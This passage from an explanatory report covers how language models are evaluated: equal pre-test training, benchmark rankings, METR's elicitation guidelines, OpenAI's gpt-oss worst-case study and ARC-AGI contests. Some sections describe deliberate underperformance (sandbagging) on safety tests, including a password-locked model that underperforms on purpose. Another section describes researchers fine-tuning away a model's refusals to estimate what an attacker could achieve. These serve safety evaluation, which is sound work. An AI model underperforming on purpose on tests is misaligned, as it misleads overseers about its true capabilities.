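Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also looked at five tests that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had adopted for a new leaderboard in 2024, partly to avoid contamination. The company thought GPQA was uncontaminated because its creators restrict access to the questions, and MuSR because it was new. Newer models still scored higher than older ones on both tests at equal compute.

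| Test | Newer models' lead, in points | Gap after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8k | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last two gaps remained statistically significant. The practice data may have been a poor match, since MMLU Pro has ten options per question and the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, training reduced the newer models' lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Newer models may also have had a small real advantage on these harder tests. The adjustment works only if every model gets enough practice for earlier differences to stop mattering, which is hard to check when a gap remains.

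Unequal practice can also mislead somebody choosing between families of models. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia on both MMLU and GSM8k, and every Pythia model appeared to be guessing. Once all three families had the same training, they improved with compute in nearly the same way. Models moved almost five places on average in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16. The original scores still accurately described the models as released, but they were much less useful to somebody planning to train one further.

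### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models and appears quite suddenly in larger ones. Such jumps matter for safety because they suggest that we can't use tests on small models to predict what the next large one will do. MMLU seems to be a good example, since the older models in the study stayed near guessing level up to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then improved quickly.

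Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested these models repeatedly while training them on multiple-choice questions. With more practice, the improvement began at smaller scales. After 64,000 examples, it began at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 23 times less compute than before. Scores also became easier to predict, with a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explaining 95% of the variation, up from 63%. On GSM8k, 320,000 examples moved the starting point from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ operations.

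Other researchers had blamed sudden jumps on all-or-nothing scoring. Even if a model's confidence in the right answer rises gradually, its accuracy can still jump when that answer becomes its top choice. A Brier score instead gives partial credit for partial confidence. The jump on MMLU remained under a Brier score, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

As with Firestone's image networks, retraining alone can't show whether the small models had the ability all along. The cloze results are more helpful because they need no retraining. MMLU scores rose smoothly with scale in the cloze format, which suggests that small models knew some of the answers but failed at the multiple-choice format. There is no comparable evidence for GSM8k. A jump in scores among models tested without retraining is therefore poor evidence that a new ability appeared at that scale, although anyone who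 uses the models without retraining will see the jump.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Nobody can reliably detect or forbid training on the test task, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend that testers give every language model the same, sufficient amount of it. Olympic organisers took a similar approach to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Games in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and it became common.

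Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, maths and medicine. For each benchmark, they trained every model on up to 50,000 examples separate from the test questions. They tried several training settings, used a third set of questions to pick the best version, and tested that version. This produced 1,464 trained models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. They call the resulting score a measure of a model's "potential", as opposed to its performance as released.

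They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order, and measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose one test ranks four models P, Q, R, S and another ranks them P, R, Q, S. Five of the six pairs of models keep the same order and one pair, Q and R, is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

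Under direct evaluation, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After equal training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two maths tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Showing the models five worked examples before each question, a lighter form of preparation, raised the average only to 0.61.

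Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the whole table of scores. This method finds the single number per model that best accounts for the differences in the table, then a second number for what remains, and so on. The first number explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal training. Among the Qwen models alone, it explained 93% after training. This first number was higher for models with more pretraining compute. Much of the apparent variety in the models' strengths may therefore have come from differences in what they had practised.

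Some of this agreement only reflects the wide range of model sizes. A model with 14 billion parameters will beat one with 70 million on almost any test, so including both makes rankings look consistent. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average τ was 0.19 before training and 0.28 after it. At 0.28, two benchmarks still disagree about which model is better in more than a third of pairs. People usually choose between models of similar size, because size determines the cost of running them. One benchmark remains a weak guide to another for that choice, even after equal training.

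### Whether potential carries over to unfamiliar tasks

There is some reason to hope that it does. If one underlying factor largely determines how well models do after practice, a model that ranks highly on 24 tests will probably rank highly on a 25th. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of this factor before any of the extra training. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia, research abstracts and a question-and-answer site, using only text from 2025, after all the models had been released. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the rankings on the benchmarks after training, with an average τ of 0.78. Equal training therefore seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. The agreement was much weaker, at 0.51, for models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions.

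But a 25th test would resemble the others only if it came with a training set, and an unfamiliar task has none. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and they trained every model on each task before testing it. In Chollet's terms, the models had a great deal of relevant experience and the generalisation difficulty was low. The rankings show which models do best after a lot of practice, and a different model might do best with none.

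The choice of tests also limits the conclusion. Most were multiple-choice tests on short texts, and the researchers dropped five candidate tests because more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, didn't improve with training. Tests on which training works poorly might have produced less tidy rankings. A factor that dominates these 24 tests might also matter less in a quite different task, such as an unfamiliar game.

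A better test of novelty would give all the models the same practice and then change the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did a little of this when they trained models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and tested them on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The practice carried over, mostly as skill with the format. This is useful for comparing fairly what the models know, but it gives hardly any evidence of how they would handle a task with unfamiliar rules.

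None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger commercial models of 2026. Equal training also isn't always possible, because some companies don't let outsiders train their models and many newer benchmarks have no training set. Even when it is possible, it doesn't guarantee equal total experience. The training sets were public, so some models may have already been trained on them, and for those models the added training was partly repetition.

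### Preparing a model as much as possible

Equal treatment is of little use to someone who needs to know whether a model could help with an attack. A low score is reassuring only if the model failed for lack of ability, and not because of a problem that a determined user could fix, such as a refusal, a clumsy prompt or missing software. Evaluators therefore improve the prompts, tools and harness, and often train the model further, to find out how much it can do. This process, called elicitation, is the main work of an upper-bound evaluation.

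Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, give three reasons for testing an improved version of a model. Somebody might steal or download the model and train it. Even if nobody can, many users will try many prompts and tools. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in a safety test while leaving most of its ability intact. A developer who wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark to impress customers may prefer a low score on a safety test.

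In METR's procedure, evaluators look for the model's failures on a development set of tasks and try to fix them. They then score the model on a separate test set, because they could otherwise tailor their fixes to the tasks that decide the score. If the improved model does far better on the development set than on the test set, METR treats this as a warning that the fixes are tailored to the development tasks. In a related protocol, METR (2024) suggests the public part of its own task collection as a starting point for the development set.

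How evaluators handle a failure depends on its likely cause. If a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, METR calls the failure "spurious". Evaluators may then fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, and attempts to fix this on the development set have not worked, they count the failure. Some problems fall between these two kinds. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can correct such a problem during the test, or look for a general fix beforehand and accept the failures that remain.

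Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 15 for spurious reasons and fails the other 45 for lack of skill. METR's rules allow evaluators to report a score of 55, even if the model never completed the extra 15 tasks. That score would be an odd record of the model's performance, but it is a more realistic estimate than 40 of what somebody could soon get from the model.

Even when evaluators prepare a model as much as possible, METR's guidelines forbid training it on solutions to the test tasks. Evaluators may exclude a task that the model has memorised, but only with specific evidence, such as long passages copied from an existing solution. An unusually high score isn't enough by itself. This standard is stricter than that of many benchmark critics, who discount a result if the score is suspicious. In a safety test, throwing out a real success could leave a danger unnoticed.

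METR also proposes testing the evaluators with a model trained to perform below its ability unless it sees a password. The evaluators work on the model without the password, and their final score should match the unlocked model's performance. METR doesn't require this check, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation under them.

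### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran this kind of evaluation before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore treats a reasonable range of modifications by malicious users, including further training, as something a rigorous test must cover.

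In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the larger model's refusals and improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. They didn't release the modified versions.

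OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model that it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from an outside organisation, the two models were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training produced a slight gain, within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field.

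On one of the biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the level set by human experts. A direct evaluation would have been inadequate here, because the zero reflected the model's training to refuse and was useless as an estimate of what it could do. On another test, which involved finding errors in laboratory procedures, the model still scored below the experts after targeted training. That low score is more informative because it persisted after practice and can't be explained by refusals.

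Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other companies, to see how much risk releasing it would add. They lacked the capacity to give those models the same malicious training, so the comparison favoured gpt-oss. A competitor that matched gpt-oss without this training was probably at least as capable. Unequal practice weakens a conclusion less when it biases the scores against that conclusion.

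### What a low score can rule out

An upper-bound evaluation can't prove an upper bound, because a better method may exist. To argue that a danger is absent, evaluators need to add a safety margin for the methods they didn't try. If they consider a score of 50 dangerous and the best score they found is 30, they need a reason to think no available method would add another 20 points.

Varied attempts to improve a model provide such a reason if they all stall at about the same level. Besides their main cybersecurity training run, Wallace and colleagues tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from another model, and having it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points. They also estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the hardest set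 of hacking puzzles. Needing that many attempts is a bigger obstacle for attackers trying to stay unnoticed on a live system than for those who can make hundreds of attempts in private.

However, all these attempts came from one company over a short period, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill, their tools were simple, and they did no further pretraining. The bound also weakens over time, because anyone can apply methods that nobody had thought of in August 2025 to the same gpt-oss weights.

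METR accepts that no evaluator can rule out every possible improvement. Another team might try 100 strategies and find one that raises the score a lot within a week. METR therefore asks evaluators in its guidelines to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team would try to beat their score. If it beat the score by a lot, evaluators would know that the original safety margin was too small and could choose a larger one next time.

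The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses similar language. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), under the Code, elicitation methods should be at least "state-of-the-art" and should minimise the risk that testers underestimate a model or are deceived by it. The methods should also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as its expected use. METR (2025) included the same standard in a sample safety framework for companies, along with a requirement for safety margins. The UK's AI Security Institute gives its own testers a checklist for finding serious failures and trying out prompts and tools.

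The phrase "state-of-the-art" ties the required effort to what experts know at the time of the test, so two evaluations that meet the Code a year apart may involve quite different preparation. If the later model scores higher, the cause may be a better model or better testing methods. Comparing the two models would require running the new methods on the old one. Matching the abilities of likely attackers also makes the claim narrower than "the model can't do this", since it leaves out anyone with more skill or money than the evaluators assumed.

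A high score in such an evaluation needs fewer qualifications, provided that the test measures something dangerous and the model hasn't memorised the answers. Somebody has found a way to get the model to do the task, and an attacker might find it too. An attack does the same harm whether the model worked it out from general principles or practised on hundreds of similar problems. But the same score would be very weak evidence of competence in novel situations, because the evaluators did everything they could to make the situation familiar.

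The cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss give limited evidence of how much such practice helps on broader tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 self-contained puzzles and also tested it in simulated networks, where it had to plan and connect many steps. Without hints, it solved none of the network scenarios before or after the training, and neither did o3. Because every score was zero, the test couldn't show small improvements. Still, the researchers report that most of the cybersecurity failures they saw came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and that practice on more puzzles had done little to correct them.

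## Hidden sets of one-off puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A held-out set offers little protection against practice on the same kind of task. When Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019, he tried to solve this problem by giving each task its own rule. In principle, this makes every puzzle a one-off problem that can't be practised for. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules.

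### An ARC task and the rules around it

An ARC task begins with a few demonstration pairs, usually three. Each pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets one or more test inputs and has to produce the whole output grid for each, with every cell correct. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the task files represent as digits. In this invented task, 0 is the background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

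```
Example 1           Example 2          Test

0 0 3               0 6 0              3 0 6
3 0 0  →  3 3 3     6 0 0  →  6 6      3 0 6  →  ?
0 6 3               0 0 3              0 6 6
```

A person might notice that the output is a row of the more common colour, with one cell for each time that colour appears. The answer to the test would then be 6 6 6 6. Removing any colour that appears only once and lining up the remaining cells also fits both examples, but it gives a row of six cells, because green appears twice in the test grid. ARC allows two attempts at each test input, so a solver who thought of both rules could submit both answers.

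The rules of the test exclude several shortcuts. Since each task has its own rule and only a few examples, a solver can't recall an answer or pick up a statistical pattern from thousands of cases. The tasks assume only "Core Knowledge", which includes the idea of an object, basic topology and simple arithmetic. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically acquire these concepts before the age of four, so knowing more facts or words shouldn't help. Guessing is useless because the whole grid must be right, and even a 3 × 3 output has a billion possible colourings. Solvers get a second attempt, which helps with ambiguous tasks but isn't enough for trial and error.

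ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, plus 120 semi-private and 120 fully private ones. Commercial models are tested only on the semi-private set. In the ARC Prize, an annual contest, the organisers run entrants' programs on their own machines without internet access, which prevents leaks and stops the programs from looking anything up. Each program has at most 12 hours on four graphics chips to solve both hidden sets, which limits brute force. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that one current open model could generate about 62,000 tokens per test input in that time, enough for one long attempt but not two.

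Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public without training, so impossible tasks can't explain a low score. But none of these rules limits what developers do with the public tasks before the test.

### Contest scores from 2020 to 2026

The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, it searched for combinations of hand-written grid operations that solved each task. The program hadn't learned anything from practice, but its programmers had chosen the operations and could have studied the public tasks first. They may therefore have partly anticipated the hidden tasks, even though those tasks were new to the program.

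The winning score in 2024 was 53.5%. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that contest. The main advance was test-time training on each task's demonstration pairs. The rules permitted this because the program received no information beyond what the test supplied.

The contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and the winning score fell to 24%. The winning team, NVARC, combined test-time training with a large number of artificial practice tasks (synthetic data). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, compares seven systems tested on both versions. All of them scored lower on the second, losing between 23% and 77% of their original scores. These drops could reflect specialisation in ARC-AGI-1, but also the greater difficulty of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have rules with more steps (2.7 on average instead of 1.3). The survey puts average human accuracy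 at 76% on the first version and 60% on the second, a relative fall of 21%. The system with the smallest drop lost about as much as people did, so specialisation is a more plausible explanation for the system that lost 77%.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on the private tasks, and four teams passed the 85% target, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page had already announced that 2026 would be the test's last year in the contest.

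Better preparation and better models both contributed to the rise from 24%, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the leaderboard used during the contest. It starts from an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model work separately, each writing and testing small programs that transform the grids. Another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For one of the submissions, Frieder trained the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

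An entry built on an open model also inherits whatever the model's makers trained it on. The contest's machines are offline during the test, but the model was pretrained long before, and the public ARC tasks have been on the web for years. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, at 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the 2025 winner's score, without any work by a contestant. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the contest leaderboard. A model that small can't have reached that score through broad knowledge of the web, so narrow preparation must be able to produce at least a third of the available marks.

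### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI let the organisers test an early version of its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks, where GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. The organisers tested it with 6 samples (separate runs) per task and then with 1,024.

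OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% | — |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | — |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
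| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |

Chollet called the preview's result a genuine breakthrough. His main argument was that years of making language models larger had barely raised their scores, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o. A system that only retrieves stored procedures should fail when every task needs a new one. He suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning to put together a new procedure for each task. The rules also allowed the training, since the public training set exists to teach the basic concepts that the hidden tasks require.

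Melanie Mitchell, a researcher on abstraction in people and machines, objected to the training. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes Mitchell as writing that "the solver should not need much specific 'training'", whether on ARC in general or on each task. Three hundred solved practice tasks are a lot of help if the aim is to see whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from three examples. Mitchell proposed testing such systems on variants of the tasks, and on the same concepts outside ARC.

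The two readings differ mainly over how much those 300 tasks contributed. The best check would have been to test the same model without the ARC training, at the same computing budget. ARC Prize had not tested such a version when it announced the result, and OpenAI shared no further details about the training.

The released o3 is a poor substitute for that experiment. OpenAI said it hadn't directly trained this version on ARC, and it scored 23 to 35 points lower than the preview did with 6 samples. But it was also a different model, with less computing power during the test, the ability to process images and further training for use in products. Its training data probably still included some ARC material from the web. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and the organisers counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only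 60%, so the missing answers don't explain the whole gap, but nobody can say how much of it came from practice.

Raising the sampling budget from 6 samples to 1,024 took about 172 times as much computing and added 12 points. The model reached most of its score with 6 samples, though these were long, at about 56,000 tokens each. By ARC Prize's later price estimates, the larger budget raised the cost per task from $26 to $4,560, while a person would do a task for about $5.

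How to interpret o3's lead also depends on which system it is compared with. The contest entries had also trained on the public tasks, so o3's advantage over them was mostly in size and computing power. GPT-4o had no comparable ARC training on record, so we can't tell from its 5% score how much of o3's lead came from a better design.

Chollet's reading is partly right. The o3 preview solved many tasks whose particular rules it had probably never met, which simple recall can't explain. But ARC-AGI-1 was weaker evidence of adaptation than it seemed, since ARC Prize concedes that simply enumerating possible programs could have scored up to 50% years earlier. o3 had also practised this kind of puzzle, so the result didn't show how it would do on a kind it hadn't practised. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy sampling.

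Mitchell and others later ran something like the proposed test on ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles each built around one concept. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues, includes a puzzle about top and bottom for which o3 produced the correct grid but gave a rule that didn't use that concept and failed on two of the demonstration pairs. A model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer, so this doesn't prove that o3 lacked the concept. But ARC scores only the grid, and this example shows that a correct grid doesn't guarantee that the solver found the intended rule.

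### How lookalike tasks can defeat a hidden set

The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a model can do well on hidden tasks even if none of them have leaked. A developer asks the model to invent more tasks in the style of the public ones and to solve them. Software checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The improved model can then invent and solve more tasks. The process can produce millions of examples because checking a grid needs no human judgement.

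A simplified calculation shows why quantity matters. Suppose that every ARC rule is a sequence of steps from a list of 50 operations, such as "rotate" or "keep the largest object". There are then 50³, or 125,000, three-step rules. If a developer generates N tasks at random and there are K equally likely rules, the chance that a particular rule turns up at least once is about:

1 − e^(−N/K)

With a million three-step tasks, N/K is 8 and the chance is over 99.9%. The model would almost certainly have practised the rule in a hidden three-step task, even if nobody had leaked it. There are 6.25 million four-step rules, so a million tasks would have only about a 15% chance of including a particular one, but ten million would have an 80% chance. Longer rules therefore protect a test only until developers can generate more practice tasks. Real ARC rules don't come from a list like this, but a model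 doesn't need to have practised the exact rule, because it can often adapt a similar one.

Developers of ARC systems have used generators of this sort for years. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes two of them. RE-ARC uses a small program for each of the 400 original training puzzles to produce new grids that follow the same rule but vary in features such as colour, size and number of objects. BARC mutates and recombines the public puzzles into many thousands of variations. Practice with RE-ARC makes a model better at known rules, and BARC's recombinations are closer to the puzzles in a hidden set.

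*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the choice of practice tasks matters by training the same network on different synthetic datasets, with the same schedule and evaluation. The network solved 28.5% of ARC-AGI-2 in two attempts after training on synthetic tasks modeled on ARC-AGI-1. It did clearly better after training on tasks modeled on ARC-AGI-2's own 1,000 training tasks, and the researchers call this matched data the largest single influence on the score. Since the network's design was the same, the gain came from the resemblance between practice and test.

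The usual check for overfitting wouldn't reveal practice on lookalike tasks. Testers compare a system's scores on public and hidden tasks and suspect overfitting if the public score is much higher. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% on the public evaluation tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones for a system built on commercial models. Land attributes the small gap partly to technical problems during the official run. The small gap is good evidence that the system hadn't memorised the public answers. But practice on lookalikes would raise both scores, because the foundation designs the sets to be comparable, so the gap should be small with or without such practice.

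### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

The foundation believes that developers of leading models have, by accident or on purpose, trained on enough ARC-like material to weaken both tests. Its published evidence comes from a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as arrays of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid," which matches ARC's colour code.

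Chance is a poor explanation. A model that named two of the ten colours at random would match both digits about once in 90 tries, and there was no obvious reason for Gemini 3 to mention colours at all. The organisers presumably read many transcripts, which would make one lucky match less surprising, but it is far more likely that Gemini 3 recognised the format and had learned the code.

The line is strong evidence of exposure to ARC but weak evidence of deliberate practice. The code is part of the public ARC material, so a model could have learned it from discussions of the puzzles without attempting a single one, let alone practising on millions of similar puzzles. The line is also no sign that hidden tasks leaked, since public and hidden tasks use the same colours. It is hardly any evidence of how much the exposure affected the score, and ARC Prize (2025) admits that it is "not precisely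 sure how much" such exposure helps.

An experiment in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to measuring an effect. The researchers replaced the digits in the public evaluation tasks with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Changing the characters shouldn't affect a solver that has understood the rule, and the researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual digits.

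That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has the same weakness as the disguised programming tasks that Chen and colleagues used. Language models' training data contains far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, so a model with no prior exposure to ARC might also have shown part of the drop. The researchers describe the study as preliminary, and it covers only one model. Repeating the experiment with an unpublished puzzle format would help, because any drop there would have to come from the symbols themselves.

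### New items and new kinds

A task can be new in different ways. Rearranging the green and magenta cells in the puzzle above produces a new item with the same rule. A puzzle in which magenta cells fall to the bottom of the grid has a different rule, but its format and the idea of falling objects are still familiar. A task with no demonstration pairs, where the solver has to discover the goal by acting, would be a new kind of task.

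*Continual-ARC* (2026), a test of how systems learn over a long series of tasks, shows how much work it takes just to get new rules. Its designers had AI agents invent rules for a private set and told them to avoid standard ARC themes, such as gravity or completing a symmetrical pattern, unless they added a twist that changed the rule. The designers then ran each new rule's solution program on all 1,920 public tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and dropped six rules whose programs each solved one to three of those tasks. This check catches rules that have already been published, but it misses rules that combine familiar parts in a new order, and large-scale practice on similar puzzles prepares a model for those.

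The hidden ARC tasks mostly use new rules in a familiar format. A score of 91.25% on them is good evidence that a system will solve more ARC puzzles, including ones nobody has written yet, but a separate test is needed to show whether it can solve a different kind of problem. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The first score was a poor predictor of the second, though the gap doesn't reflect specialisation alone, because the games also require exploration and memory.

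The ARC Prize Foundation now advises designers to make private tasks differ in kind from anything they publish. Such a test would be harder to prepare for, but the meaning of a low score would be less clear, since a system might fail just by misunderstanding the format. ARC-AGI-2 avoided this problem by keeping the 2019 format, so developers had more than five years' worth of solvers, generators and practice tasks ready when it came out.

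## Learning from the test's own examples

A model can keep preparing for an ARC puzzle after the test starts, because every task comes with a few solved examples. Most language models use these through in-context learning, in which the examples and the test grid go into the model's input and it produces an answer without changing its weights. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model designed to learn ARC rules this way. Test-time training instead uses the examples to update the weights before the model answers.

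### Training on a single task

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, set out the method for language models. The invented green and magenta puzzle from the previous section illustrates it. It has two solved examples, in which the output is a row of the more common colour, and a test grid whose answer the testers keep hidden.

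1. **Hold out an example.** The program hides the output of example 2 and asks the model to predict it (6 6) from example 1 and the second input. Then it swaps the two examples. A task with three examples gives three practice puzzles like this, and more if the program also changes the order of the remaining examples.
2. **Multiply the data.** The program rotates, flips or recolours all the grids of a practice puzzle in the same way. After a quarter turn the output is a column instead of a row, but this is true of every pair, so the puzzle still has one consistent rule. Akyürek and colleagues stopped at 250 practice puzzles per task.
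3. **Update.** The model trains briefly on the practice puzzles. Only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, changes.
4. **Predict.** The model answers several transformed versions of the real test, and the program reverses the transformation on each answer.
5. **Vote.** The program keeps the three most frequent answers for each transformation, then submits the two most frequent overall, since ARC allows two attempts.
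6. **Discard.** The program removes the adapter, and the next task starts from the original model.

If θ stands for the original weights and δ for the adapter, step 3 looks for the δ that minimises this sum:

Σ loss(yⱼ | xⱼ, other examples; θ + δ)

Each term in the sum corresponds to one practice puzzle, with held-out input xⱼ and known output yⱼ. The loss is large when the model gives the right output a low probability. The sum doesn't include the answer to the real test grid, so the method doesn't leak it.

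Three examples can supply a lot of practice. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measure it by multiplying the number of examples, the number of variants of the task and the number of times the model sees each variant. In one of their settings this comes to 3 × 1,001 × 100, or 300,300 presentations for a single puzzle. The variants contain no new facts about the puzzle, but the programmers made them knowing that ARC rules usually still hold after rotation and recolouring. In Chollet's terms, this knowledge is a prior. Someone facing an unfamiliar kind of task wouldn't know which changes kept the rule intact.

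### How much the update adds

Akyürek and colleagues trained a language model of 8 billion parameters on synthetic ARC-like puzzles. When the model was given each task's examples only in its context, it solved 18.3% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. With test-time training and voting, it solved 47.1%. Some of this gain must come from the voting, which needs no training. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports the two effects separately for another system, an early version of which won an ARC contest in 2023. Voting over transformed grids multiplied that system's accuracy on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by 2.6, and test-time training multiplied it by a further 3. Because the tasks were private, leaked answers are unlikely to explain these gains.

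To see which parts of the method mattered, Akyürek and colleagues removed them one at a time, using a smaller model and 80 public tasks. The full method raised the number of solved tasks from about 5 to 29. (The paper prints these as percentages, but its other figures make sense only if they are counts.) The model solved 16 fewer tasks without the rotated and recoloured copies, and 11 fewer when it practised on each example without the others as context. The update apparently works best when it trains the model to use examples in context, so the two ways of learning complement each other more than they compete.

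The gain was smaller outside ARC. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language tasks such as matching brackets and recommending films, the model scored 50.5% with ten examples in context and 57.8% with test-time training. The researchers had no rotations or recolourings to use there and had done no special training beforehand. On one task, evaluating true-or-false expressions, test-time training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 80.4%.

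The method also scored lower on hidden ARC tasks than on public ones. Combined with another team's program-writing system, it reached 61.9% on the public tasks but 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Akyürek and colleagues suspect the hidden tasks differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public tasks, and that the underlying model's pretraining data may have included public tasks. Any of these could have widened the gap.

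### One task, all tasks, or one task after another

The method above is per-task adaptation, in which the model learns from one task's examples and then forgets them. In joint adaptation, a system trains on the examples from all the test tasks together before answering any of them. In cumulative adaptation, it takes the tasks in order and carries what it learned from each into the next. People call all three "test-time training" and usually report scores without specifying which one they used.

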